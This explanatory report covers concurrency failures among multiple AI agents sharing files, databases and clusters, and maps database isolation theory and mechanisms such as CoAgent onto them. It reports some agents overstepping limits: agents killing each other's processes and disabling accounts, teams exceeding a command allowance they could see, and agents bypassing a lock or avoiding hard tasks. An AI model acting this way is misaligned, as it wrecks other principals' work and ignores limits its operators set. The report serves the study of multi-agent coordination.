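# Incoherent shared states produced by individually reasonable AI agents

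## Agents, shared systems and five tests of coherence

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by reading and changing things such as files, databases, calendars and servers. Several agents often work at once on the same code or the same machines. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists products that work this way, including Kimi Agent Swarm, which puts up to a hundred agents on one job. Each agent can do its own task correctly while the system they share ends up in a state nobody wanted. The result might be a program that no longer compiles, a booking for the wrong date, or a trial server set up with software that the operators are removing. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when many ordinary programs began writing to one database, and they developed guarantees against it. Those guarantees rest on assumptions about the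 programs that agents do not always satisfy.

### Reads, writes and the time between them

An agent interacts with its surroundings only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "open this file" or "restart this server". The software around the model executes each call and adds the result to the model's context, the running text the model works from. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides these actions into reads, which leave the surroundings unchanged, and writes, which change them. Sending a message is a write because it alters the recipient's mailbox. The paper also distinguishes private from shared state by who can change it. An agent's context is private because only that agent can directly alter it. Any file, record, setting or live system that other agents can also modify is shared state.

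Some designers have agents share state on purpose. In one design in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the agents have no coordinator and work together only by reading and writing a common database, file system or document. Other agents share state because they happen to use the same system. *Worse Together* (2026) gives the examples of computing clusters and merge queues (the line in which code changes wait to enter a project), where different users' agents interact although nobody put them on a team.

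A value that an agent has read stays unchanged in its context. Lyu and colleagues point out that the agent keeps treating it as current at every later step, even after someone else has changed the original. A tool call finishes in milliseconds, but the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds or minutes, so other agents have plenty of time to change the value.

Two kinds of accident follow from this. A stale read is an action based on a value that another agent has since changed. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads a file of helper functions and writes code that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function, so the code calls a function that no longer exists. A lost update is a change that another writer silently overwrites. For example, two agents open the same version of a file, one speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file,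 and whichever saves last overwrites the other's work. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's widely used agent application, with the project's own regression test.

An invariant, a term from databases, is a condition that the shared state must always satisfy. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) describe a payroll system in which every employee has a unique ID number and belongs to exactly one department. If two clerks each add an employee at the same moment and both take the next free number, the ID numbers are no longer unique, even though each clerk followed the rule as far as they could see.

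### What "individually reasonable" means

Shapiro and Sutra (2018), in *Database consistency models*, use the term individual correctness for transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that belong together. A transaction is individually correct if, running alone, it takes the database from one state in which the invariants hold to another such state. Bailis and colleagues conclude that when every transaction preserves correctness in isolation, so does any run equivalent to executing the transactions one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They assume that an agent working alone, from a state that satisfies its premises, will fulfill the intent of its task. They call this success rather than correctness because a language model's output varies from run to run.

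An AI agent is individually reasonable if its actions would have been correct had it been working alone on what it observed. "Alone" means that there are no other writers, so nothing changes between the agent's read and its write. "On what it observed" means that its actions are judged against the information in its context, not the actual state of the system.

Being reasonable is a much weaker requirement than being faultless, because a reasonable agent may be poorly informed. Khan describes a hypothetical flight-booking agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends some seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books the 14th, even though every layer of the software has worked as designed.

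A reasonable agent may also have bad instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three agents the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, and at first told none of them about the others. Each task makes sense alone, but most of what the agents did next does not. They began killing each other's processes and disabling each other's accounts, which does not count as "correct had it been working alone" on any reading. "Reasonable" therefore describes particular actions given particular information, not a whole run, let alone a model.

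An experiment by Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, shows how the label "individually reasonable" can become doubtful. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared an allowance of 20 command runs. Each used runs for good reasons and none was in charge of the total, so the agents looked reasonable even though the team exceeded the allowance in all five trials. Heng then showed them the live count, and the team still went over the allowance in four out of five trials. It is hard to call an agent reasonable when it can see that the allowance is used up and runs another command anyway.

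### The canary anomaly

Lyu and colleagues measured a case that fits the label much better. It took place on Kubernetes, an open source platform that runs applications in containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes' *Overview* explains that the platform continuously drives the cluster towards a state its operators have declared. A "deployment" is the cluster's entry for one application. It specifies an image (the packaged software to run) and a number of replicas (the running copies). To try a release on a small scale, operators add a canary deployment, which Kubernetes' *Managing Workloads* describes as running beside the main deployment and taking a share of live traffic before the full rollout.

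In the experiment, a faulty rollout had left three deployments, geo, profile and reservation, on a bad image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B's unrelated task was to read which image geo was currently running and create a canary, geo-canary, with the same image and zero replicas, ready for the next release window.

| Time | Action | Cluster afterwards | What the agents have on record |
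|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (faulty rollout already in place) | geo, profile and reservation on the bad image | nothing yet |
| early, time not recorded | A lists the deployments | unchanged | A: three deployments to repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | unchanged | B: geo runs the bad image (true at this moment) |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary from what it read | canary on the bad image | A: still three to repair, which is now out of date |
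| 8.2 s | A repairs its three deployments | all three on the good image, canary still on the bad one | B: geo runs the bad image, which is now out of date |

If the agents had taken turns, the canary would have ended up on the good image in either order. If A goes first, geo is already on the good image when B reads it, so B copies the good image. If B goes first, the canary starts on the bad image, but it exists by the time A lists the deployments, so A repairs it as a fourth mismatch. The concurrent run left the canary on the bad image, which neither order can produce, though it took only 31.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 for the two tasks in sequence.

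Both agents reported success because each checked its work against its own record. B had been told to mirror geo's image and had mirrored the image it read. A had repaired everything on its list. The cluster raised no alarm, because a canary with zero replicas does nothing until it receives traffic in the release window. Giving each agent its own objects to write would not have prevented the problem, which came from what the agents read. Their writes never overlapped, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one.

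Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent erred and that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems right for B but is less certain for A. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A set it aside as outside the incident it had been asked to fix. Had the canary been there at the first scan, it would have counted as a fourth mismatch. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. A still meets the definition above, because an agent working alone never sees a new deployment appear halfway through its task, but this shows how lenient the definition is. The case was also constructed. The repair task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark, and the researchers wrote B's task by hand so that the two agents would collide. The case proves that such a collision can happen on a live cluster, but not how often it does.

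### Five tests

The final state of the canary run is wrong in a different way from, say, two copies of a file that disagree. Five tests distinguish the ways a shared state can go wrong, and a state is incoherent if it fails any of the tests.

1. Agreement: do all copies of the same item agree? A trip record that reads 14 June on one server and 21 June on another, and stays like that, fails.
2. Serial order: could the tasks, run one at a time in some order, have produced this state? The file from which one agent's bug fix has vanished under another agent's save fails, since either order would have kept both changes.
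3. Fit: do the parts satisfy the invariants and make sense together? Code that calls a function under its old name fails.
4. Settling: does the state come to rest once the tasks are finished? Two agents that keep answering each other's notes in a shared document, with no new findings, fail.
5. Fidelity: is the state true of the world, and compatible with what the agents' principals (the people or organisations they act for) asked for? A log that lists a change as done after something has silently undone it fails.

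Agreement allows copies on different machines to lag behind one another for a while. Shapiro and Sutra use "divergence" only for copies that persistently return different values. The serial-order test is based on serializability, which leaves the order of concurrent tasks open and is the strongest of the common guarantees that do so.

Settling is a property of a whole run rather than a snapshot, and it can fail even when running the tasks one after another, in any order, would have ended well. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two numbers, x and y. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and the agents each take one turn, the first sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and they stop. But if the system tells each agent whenever the other changes something, the change to y sends the first agent back to x, which sends the second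 back to y, and the halving never ends.

The canary state passes agreement, because only one cluster is live, and settling, because both agents stopped. It fails serial order for the reasons given. It also fails fit, because the canary was supposed to match the live geo and does not, and fidelity, because whoever ordered the repair wanted the bad image gone.

Other failures pass and fail different tests. Khan's wrong-date booking passes serial order, because booking the flight first and changing the date afterwards would also produce a ticket for the 14th and a record that reads the 21st (unless changing the date was also meant to include rebooking). A guarantee of serializability would therefore allow that state, even though it fails fit and leaves the traveller with a ticket for the wrong date. With the three translations into different languages, running the agents in turn would leave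 the program in the language of whichever agent went last. That state passes the first four tests, but two of the three principals don't get the language they wanted. Lyu and colleagues would call this a failure of specification and not of concurrency, because the tasks were not well posed. Such conflicts can also arise without a mistake in the instructions. *Worse Together* warns that agents may serve users whose goals really do compete, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a separate category for such cases, in which each agent can pursue its task as specified and the collective outcome still gets worse.

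The tests also require different kinds of knowledge. A program can check agreement just by comparing copies. Serial order is harder to check with agents than with ordinary transactions, because a language model may act differently when rerun. In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues wrote out the expected result of each order by hand and compared each run with those results. Checking fit requires stated invariants and a view of the shared state as a whole. Heng describes three agents of which the first and second must match, the second and third must match, and the first and third must differ. Any two of these demands can be met together, but all three cannot, so a reviewer who checks them two at a time finds nothing wrong. Checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the shared records, because the records can agree with one another and still describe a change that is no longer in force.

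## What isolation and consistency models guarantee

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. It ends in either a commit, which makes all its changes permanent, or an abort, which undoes them. Papadimitriou (1979), in *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, uses a simpler model in which a transaction reads some items, performs a "possibly lengthy local computation", and then writes some items.

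That describes an AI agent's task fairly well, with the model's reasoning as the lengthy computation. Unlike an ordinary database program, however, an agent may not mark where its transaction begins and ends. Yang and colleagues list the resulting design choices. The agent can declare the boundaries itself, which requires the model to understand them, or the surrounding software can infer them. A transaction can cover a single action or a whole subtask.

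Isolation levels, which are easily confused with consistency models, limit how far concurrent transactions can interfere with one another, across any number of items. Consistency models limit which values an operation can return from a single object or from several copies of it.

### Isolation levels

Read committed is a fairly weak isolation level and the default in many database products. It stops a transaction from reading changes that another transaction has not yet committed. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a $40 transfer between two bank accounts that hold $50 each. Without any isolation, an auditor could read the first account after the withdrawal and the second before the deposit, and find a total of $60. Read committed prevents this. But the auditor can still read the first account before the transfer and the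 second after the transfer has committed, and find $140, an anomaly called read skew. Read committed also allows lost updates.

Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data committed before it started. The auditor therefore sees $50 and $50. Under a rule called first committer wins, the database aborts a transaction that tries to commit if another transaction has committed changes since the snapshot to any item it also changed. This prevents lost updates, because the second writer has to start again from the new value.

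Serializability, the basis of the serial-order test, is even stricter. Papadimitriou's definition requires the overall effect to be the same as if the users had taken turns in some order.

| Level | Dirty read (of uncommitted data) | Lost update | Read skew | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | prevented | possible | possible | possible |
| Snapshot isolation | prevented | prevented | prevented | possible |
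| Serializability | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented |

The name of an isolation level does not always match the guarantee a database provides. In *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable*, Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues (2005) set an Oracle database's isolation level to "serializable" and still produced non-serializable runs, because Oracle used that name for a form of snapshot isolation. They also noted that all the major database products shipped with non-serializable defaults. Anyone connecting agents to a database has to check both the setting and what the vendor means by it.

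### Write skew with two servers

Write skew is the only anomaly in the table that snapshot isolation permits, and it can occur with just two agents, even when both are careful. Let x be 1 if the first of two servers is up and 0 if it is down, and let y be the same for the second. At least one server must stay up, so the invariant is x + y ≥ 1. Maintenance agent A tries to shut down the first server, and agent B tries to shut down the second. Each checks the invariant first.

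| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Committed x, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads x = 1, y = 1 | | 1, 1 |
| 2 | | reads x = 1, y = 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | sets x to 0 and commits | | 0, 1 |
| 4 | | sets y to 0 and commits | 0, 0 |

Each agent saw two running servers and concluded, correctly given what it saw, that it could shut one down. The first-committer-wins rule doesn't prevent this because it blocks only concurrent writes to the same item, and A wrote only x while B wrote only y. Both commits succeed, leaving no servers running (x + y = 0).

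Serializability forbids this result. If A goes first, B reads x = 0 and y = 1, sees that its server is the last one running, and leaves it on. If B goes first, A leaves its own server on for the same reason. The possible end states are therefore (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a serializable database has to make one of the agents wait or start again.

Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, defined isolation levels with a graph of dependencies between transactions, so that the definitions would not depend on a particular mechanism such as locking. An arrow from one transaction to another means that the first must come earlier in any equivalent serial order. The graph has such an arrow if the second transaction read what the first wrote, overwrote what the first wrote, or overwrote what the first had read. The last case is called an anti-dependency. If the arrows form no cycle, sorting the transactions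 along them gives an equivalent serial order.

In the server example, A read y = 1 and B then replaced that value, so an anti-dependency runs from A to B, and A must come first. But B read x = 1 and A replaced it, so another anti-dependency runs from B to A, and B must come first. The two form a cycle, so no serial order satisfies both. Fekete and colleagues proved that every non-serializable run under snapshot isolation contains a cycle with two anti-dependencies in a row, each between transactions that overlapped in time.

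Their example is a married couple's two accounts, holding 70 and 80, where the bank allows either to be overdrawn as long as the sum stays positive. Two concurrent withdrawals of 100, one from each account, leave −30 and −20. A programmer can prevent this by making each transaction treat the balance it only reads as one it also writes, so that the first-committer-wins rule detects a collision. In the server case, A would have to claim y as well as x.

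That remedy fails when the conflict involves an item that does not exist yet. Fekete and colleagues describe a rule that no employee may work more than eight hours a day. Two transactions each look up an employee's assignments for the day, find none, and add one of five hours. Neither had an existing record to claim. Fekete and colleagues solve this by storing the daily total as a separate item, which both transactions must update. The canary anomaly is of this kind. One agent listed the deployments before the second added one, and the second copied an image before the first replaced it.

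It is less clear how often write skew occurs in practice. Fekete and colleagues suspected it was rare in real applications, and showed that TPC-C, a standard benchmark modelled on order processing, never produces it under snapshot isolation. They could show this only because they had the complete logic of the benchmark's five programs, which let them work out in advance which reads and writes might conflict. An agent that decides what to read as it runs has no such program to inspect, so an operator can't use this method to show that snapshot isolation is safe for it.

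### Consistency models for single objects

The other family starts from individual operations, and linearizability is the strongest of its common members. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its response. If one operation finishes before another begins, it must also come first in the apparent order. Once a write to a linearizable record has finished, every later read therefore returns the written value or a newer one.

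Sequential consistency, which Leslie Lamport defined earlier, drops the real-time requirement. All operations must still fit into one order that preserves each process's own sequence, but that order can differ from the one in which they actually happened. Herlihy and Wing illustrate the difference with a first-in, first-out queue that starts empty. Process A adds x. After A has finished, process B adds y, removes an item, and gets y. Sequential consistency allows this because B's two operations could be placed before A's in the order. Linearizability doesn't, because A finished adding x before B started adding y, so B should have removed x.

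Causal consistency preserves only the order of cause and effect. If an agent reads a new database schema and then posts a note about it, a reader who has seen the note cannot afterwards get the old schema. Two agents that write without having seen each other's changes have no such order between them, and different readers may see their writes in different orders. Eventual consistency is weaker again. It promises that all copies will agree at some point after the writing stops, and puts hardly any limit on what readers see before then. (Strong eventual consistency, the version that CRDTs provide, adds that any two copies which have received the same updates already agree.)

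None of these models protects an invariant that spans two objects. Linearizability shows this most clearly, because it rules out stale copies. Suppose x and y are separate linearizable records and the two maintenance agents follow the steps in the table above. Every read returns the current value and every write takes effect at once. Herlihy and Wing prove that linearizability is "local", meaning that a system is linearizable whenever each of its objects is. The whole execution is therefore linearizable, yet it leaves no server running. Linearizability covers each operation separately, but the invariant depends on what A read from y still being true when A writes to x, and B's write can come between the two.

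Herlihy and Wing describe linearizability as a special case of strict serializability (serializability that also preserves the real-time order of transactions) in which each transaction consists of one operation on one object. They recommend serializability for systems such as databases, where programmers have to preserve invariants across several objects. Under serializability, a transaction sometimes has to wait or start over, and an agent that starts over may have to repeat minutes of reasoning.

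Serializability is not local, meaning that a run across several serializable databases may not itself be serializable. Agents are likely to run into this. Suppose x is in one serializable database and y is in another. In the first, B reads x before A changes it, which is fine if B came first. In the second, A reads y before B changes it, which is fine if A came first. Each order is valid within its own database, but the two contradict each other, and both servers go down. An agent that works across a ticket tracker, a code repository and a cluster faces the same risk, even if each tool is serializable, unless something coordinates them.

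### The composition argument

Papadimitriou had already argued, as Bailis and colleagues later did, that a serializable run of individually correct transactions is itself correct. Applied to agents, the argument has three premises:

1. Each task, run alone from any coherent state, ends in a coherent state.
2. Every read and write that the tasks depend on passes through the system.
3. The run is serializable.

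If the shared state is coherent at the start, it is also coherent at the end. "Coherent" here means only that the invariants hold.

The proof is by induction. By premise 3, running the tasks one at a time in some order, T₁ to Tₙ, would produce the same final state as the actual run. Let S₀ be the starting state and Sₖ the state after the k-th task in that order. S₀ is coherent by assumption. If Sₖ₋₁ is coherent, Tₖ runs alone from a coherent state, so by premise 1 Sₖ is coherent too. Every state in the sequence is therefore coherent, including Sₙ, the final state of the actual run.

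The third premise depends on the second. A database determines serializability from the reads and writes it has recorded. If a task also depended on something unrecorded, it might have acted differently in the serial order, so the actual and serial runs might not be equivalent. This can't happen in Papadimitriou's model, because whatever a transaction writes is a function of what it read.

The randomness of language models doesn't invalidate the proof. Papadimitriou allows any function from reads to writes, and in the equivalent serial order each task that affects the outcome reads the same values as it did in the actual run. So the agent could have written the same values in the serial run. But premise 1 then has to hold for every output the model might produce. If each task preserves coherence 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 20 tasks all do so is 0.99²⁰,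 or about 82 per cent.

The argument is attractive for agents because the database doesn't need a list of the invariants. The same proof works for any invariant that the tasks individually preserve, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Discussing "An optimality theory of concurrency control for databases"* (2019) summarises a result in the other direction by Kung and Papadimitriou. If a scheduler has only syntactic information about the transactions (roughly, which items they read and write), serializability is the best it can achieve. To safely allow more concurrency, it needs some information about what the data or the operations mean.

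### Tasks that are not correct alone

Premise 1 is demanding because it must hold from every coherent starting state. Suppose nobody told the two maintenance agents that one server must stay up. If each agent is tested alone with both servers running, it shuts down its own server, the other stays up, and the agent appears to work correctly. But (0, 1) is also a coherent state, and from there agent B would shut down the last server. Running the agents one after the other therefore leaves 0 servers running in either order, and a serializable database will reproduce that result. The agents have to be given the rule, even though the database doesn't need it. In a conventional application, a programmer can write such rules into the code of each transaction, but many of the rules that agents would have to follow exist only as habits of the team they work for.

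Some requirements are also hard to state as rules, such as that the paragraphs of a document should not contradict one another. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tests a server that rejects an agent's write if an item the agent had read has since changed. In 180 trials, several agents wrote to a single shared document. A language model judge found contradictions in all of the documents written with the check on, and in 85.6 per cent of those written with it off. Khan's explanation is that without the check, later writers overwrote earlier ones and deleted some of the contradictions, while with it, every contribution survived, including the parts that disagreed. Preserving every write therefore does not ensure that the document makes sense. In another 600 runs, where each agent had its own document and only read the others', the judge found every result coherent whether the agents had read fresh or stale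 versions. No human validated the judge on this measure, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

Other tasks produce a wrong result in every order, as when three agents are told to translate one program into three different languages. Even if each task preserves every stated invariant, so that the composition argument applies and the final state satisfies them all, that state still fails the fidelity test.

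### Reads and writes that bypass the system

An agent can base a write on values it read in an earlier transaction and kept in its context, and the database has no record of that dependency. Suppose the database is fully serializable and both maintenance agents know the rule. Agent A reads x = 1 and y = 1 in one transaction, reasons for a minute, and then sets x to 0 in a second transaction. Meanwhile, agent B does the same but sets y to 0. The database has run four transactions, two that only read and two that only write. They have a valid serial order, with the reads before the writes, and the final state is (0, 0).

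The database met its isolation guarantee. A's decision depended on the value of y, which was in A's context, but the transaction that shut the server down never read y. If each agent had read and written within one transaction, the database would have stopped one of them. Software that runs every tool call in its own transaction is prone to this failure.

Khan tried to measure how much of an agent's reading a server can observe. S-Bus logs each item that an agent fetches to reconstruct what the agent has read. On Khan's main workload, with 2,100 logged steps by agents running on GPT-4o mini, the server could observe only 26.1 per cent of the references to shared items within a single step. Keeping the log for a whole session raised the coverage to 99.8 per cent of the items that agents reported using. But the agents overreported their use, by 32 per cent according to a language-model judge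 and 49 per cent according to a human annotator, so Khan puts the real coverage at under 70 per cent. On a different workload, with one agent working at a time, 7.4 per cent of references were hidden within a step, compared with 73.9 per cent on the main workload. These numbers are poor estimates for any other system, because they differ tenfold between two workloads and come from a small model that is now old. They do suggest that designers can't assume a server's log captures everything an agent relies on.

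The check worked for the reads that S-Bus could detect. When agents planned data pipelines without the check, 590 of 639 commits came from an agent whose view had diverged from the shared state. With the check, none of 638 did. Khan shows by counterexample that write skew is still possible when S-Bus cannot detect the reads.

Agents can also bypass the database by sending each other messages. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. The database's isolation level does not prevent this if the messages don't go through the database. Since a mailbox is also shared state, a system could at least order messages together with other writes.

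Writes can bypass the system too. Suppose agent B e-mails customers that the second server is about to go down, then tries to commit. The database aborts the transaction because A has already shut down the first server. Herlihy and Wing note that databases almost always combine serializability with failure atomicity, meaning they automatically undo a transaction that cannot finish. But they undo only what they control. The record for y goes back to 1, while customers still have an e-mail announcing an outage that won't happen.

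A designer can have the agent write the e-mail to a table of outgoing messages in the same transaction, and have another program send it after the commit. This keeps the write inside the system. It works for an announcement, but not when the agent needs the customer's answer before deciding what to do.

Some changes also happen outside any task. Papadimitriou's case for serializability starts from the idea that a database is a faithful model of part of the world, and that transactions represent changes in that world. If the second server crashes and its record is still 1, agent A can read both records, shut down the first server in a single serializable transaction, and leave neither server running.

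## Locks, retries and notifications for long-running agents

Serializability defines which results are acceptable, but a database also needs a procedure that produces only those results. The two standard procedures are two-phase locking, which makes conflicting transactions wait for each other, and optimistic concurrency control, which lets them all run and makes some of them start again. Lyu and colleagues point out that both remain correct when the transactions are AI agents, since an agent still acts on shared state through a sequence of reads and writes. But both become slow or expensive with agents, and many of the systems that agents work on don't support these procedures.

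### Waiting and starting again

Under two-phase locking, a transaction must lock an item before using it. A shared lock permits reading, and several transactions can hold one on the same item. An exclusive lock permits writing and blocks all other transactions from locking the item. The transaction acquires locks in the first phase and releases them in the second. In the usual version, it holds all its locks until it commits.

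Take the two maintenance agents from the previous section, which may each shut down one server as long as the other stays up:

1. A and B each take shared locks on x and y, read 1 for both, and conclude that a shutdown is safe.
2. A asks for an exclusive lock on x and has to wait, because B holds a shared lock on it.
3. B asks for an exclusive lock on y and has to wait for A.
4. This is a deadlock. The database detects it, picks a victim (say B), undoes anything B has written and releases B's locks.
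5. A sets x to 0 and commits.
6. B starts again, reads x = 0 and leaves its server running.

Under optimistic control, transactions don't wait for each other. The system records everything a transaction reads (its read set) and holds its writes in a private buffer. At commit, it checks whether another transaction has meanwhile committed a change to anything in the read set. If none has, the system applies the buffered writes in one step; otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again. In the server example, both agents buffer a shutdown and A commits first. B then fails the check because it read x, which A has changed, and on its second attempt it leaves its server on.

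### Where agents differ from ordinary transactions

Engineers designed both methods for transactions that finish in milliseconds. Agents take far longer, and some run for hours or days. If an agent keeps its locks until it finishes, every other agent that needs the same items has to wait.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some forgot to release the lock, failed while holding it, or edited the file without taking it. Software that managed the locks for the agents would prevent those mistakes, but not the waiting. Cursor then tried an optimistic scheme, in which a write failed if the state had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents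 began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy, and Cursor later had planner agents assign tasks to workers. Rejected writes may also have contributed, since a small edit is less likely to be out of date by the time an agent saves it. Lin gives no measurements to distinguish the two explanations.

Optimistic control also relies on restarts wasting little work, which is often not the case for agents. Yang and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how often tasks collide and whether waiting or repeating work is worse. They also ask whether to interrupt an agent as soon as another agent's commit invalidates what it has read. That would save computation, but the software would have to stop a model in the middle of its reasoning and later restore its state.

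The overhead is not always high. In the work that reproduced deer-flow's lost update, Khan ran 1,800 sessions on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for. An optimistic method used about 8 per cent more tokens on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens on GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many on Claude. Khan notes that this is far below the tenfold penalty people often assume. In a separate timing test on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, neither method slowed the agents by more than the ordinary variation in the models' response times.

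Both methods also require knowing what each transaction reads. Agents read widely, for example by searching a whole repository or listing everything in a cluster, and most of what they read doesn't affect what they do next. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent reads a project's instruction file, and another then adds a one-line log entry to it. Locking would have blocked the second agent and optimistic control would restart the first, even though nothing the first agent relies on has changed.

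A system can miss reads that matter. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes an agent that finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it in a different file. To prevent this with locks, the first agent would have to lock every file against new references, but it doesn't know it needs to until it is well into its task.

The last assumption is that the system can keep uncommitted writes separate from the live state, or undo them. Optimistic control needs a private buffer, and locking needs a way to undo a deadlock victim's writes. A live Kubernetes cluster has neither, so an agent debugging a deployment has to apply a change to see what it does, and by then the change has had real effects.

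### Compensating actions

If a system can neither buffer a write nor roll it back, an agent can still counteract it with a second action. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea as the "saga", which splits a long transaction into short ones that commit one after another and pairs each with a compensating action. If a trip-booking agent reserves a flight and a hotel but then can't get a visa appointment, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Each step releases its locks before the next one runs, which suits slow agents. But other agents can see and use the intermediate states, so a saga alone doesn't provide serializability.

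*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can itself fail. It also may not reverse every consequence. For example, an airline may keep a fee when a flight is cancelled. Sometimes it isn't clear whether there is anything to compensate, because a tool call that returns an error may still have taken effect.

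*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that compensation is harder still with several agents, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Suppose agent A raises a deployment from three replicas to five, and agent B then raises it from five to eight. If A's compensation sets the number back to three, it also undoes B's change.

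Few agent systems support any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author mark it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) observes that these marks don't specify which action would reverse the tool's effect, what that would cost or how long it stays possible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs an agent's tool calls and runs the matching compensations after a failure. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This default can be risky because the software would treat a payment tool that nobody had paired with a refund as harmless.

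### CoAgent: notifications in a fixed order

Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent is a software layer through which all the agents' tool calls pass. It notifies agents of conflicting changes and lets them decide what to do. A language model can often judge whether a conflict matters and redo only the affected part of its work, whereas a database has to block or restart an ordinary transaction because the transaction has no way to make that judgment. CoAgent uses compensating actions only where it can't leave the repair to an agent.

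The simplest design would notify an agent whenever anything it has read changes. This fails on the example from the first section, in which one agent must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x. Each agent's correction changes the value the other has read, which triggers another correction. In the terms of the previous section, the anti-dependencies between the two agents form a cycle.

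CoAgent breaks the cycle by ranking the agents at launch. The ranking is the serial order that the finished run has to match, and notifications go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. Suppose agent 1 sets x, agent 2 sets y, and both numbers start at 8:

| Step | Action | x, y | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both agents read x and y | 8, 8 | none |
| 2 | agent 2 sets y to half of 8 | 8, 4 | none, because agent 1 ranks earlier |
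| 3 | agent 1 sets x to half of 8 | 4, 4 | agent 2 learns that x is now 4 |
| 4 | agent 2 corrects y to half of 4 | 4, 2 | none, and both agents stop |

Running agent 1 and then agent 2 would also have given 4 and 2.

CoAgent filters reads by the same order, so an agent sees writes from earlier-ranked agents but not from later-ranked ones. If agent 1 had read y only after step 2, it would still have received 8. For files and other state that is easy to copy, CoAgent keeps a copy after every write and reads from the right one. For state such as the list of running containers, it records the list after every write. When neither method works, as with an arbitrary database query, it temporarily undoes the later-ranked writes on the live system, runs the query, and notifies the agents whose writes it undid.

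Writes take effect on the live system immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose agent 1 comes before agent 2 in the serial order, but agent 2 writes to an object first. If agent 2's write simply replaced the old value, as when it set a deployment's image, it would also have overwritten agent 1's value in the serial order, so CoAgent records agent 1's write without applying it. If agent 2's write built on the old value, for example by adding an entry to a list, CoAgent undoes it, applies agent 1's write, then reapplies agent 2's. If CoAgent has to undo several later-ranked writes, it undoes the latest-ranked first, which avoids the problem with the replica counts above.

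Every tool whose action can be undone therefore needs an inverse before anyone uses it. Each CoAgent tool has one part that saves whatever the inverse will need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database first saves its structure and rows, because they couldn't be reconstructed afterwards.

Actions such as sending an external e-mail or making a payment have no inverse. CoAgent refuses them until every earlier-ranked agent has committed, so the last agent in a long ranking may wait for all the others. *Atomix* (2026) describes a finer rule, which releases an effect once no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive. Lyu and colleagues object that *Atomix* offers no proof of correctness and doesn't cover what agents carry in their contexts from one step to the next.

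### What the guarantee rests on

Lyu and colleagues prove that, once all agents have finished and handled their notifications, the run is equivalent to executing them one at a time in rank order. The proof assigns every operation to its agent's place in the ranking, with each read returning the value it would have had there. All dependencies then point from earlier to later ranks, so they can't form a cycle. The proof needs three assumptions about the agents:

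1. Individual success, which the first section introduced: each agent would achieve its task if it worked alone.
2. Well-formedness: an agent acts on shared state only through registered tools, each of which touches only the objects it declares, and it handles each notification before its next action.
3. Self-healing: a notified agent correctly judges whether the change invalidates something its plan relies on, and redoes exactly the operations that depended on it.

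The self-healing assumption depends on the model's judgment. Software can enforce most of the well-formedness assumption, but this assumption may also depend partly on a model. When no suitable tools exist, a separate CoAgent agent, the ToolSmith, writes them on request. It specifies which objects each new tool reads and writes and how to reverse the tool's effects. If it omits an object, CoAgent won't send the notifications the proof depends on.

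The ToolSmith started with no tools and wrote 25 over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks from AIOpsLab. Twelve of the tools made changes, and it found a working inverse for each. An agent restricted to these tools completed 63 of the tasks, while an agent with free use of the command line completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools suggesting what to check. The agents weren't competing with one another in this test, so it provides little evidence about whether the declarations were complete enough to prevent conflicts.

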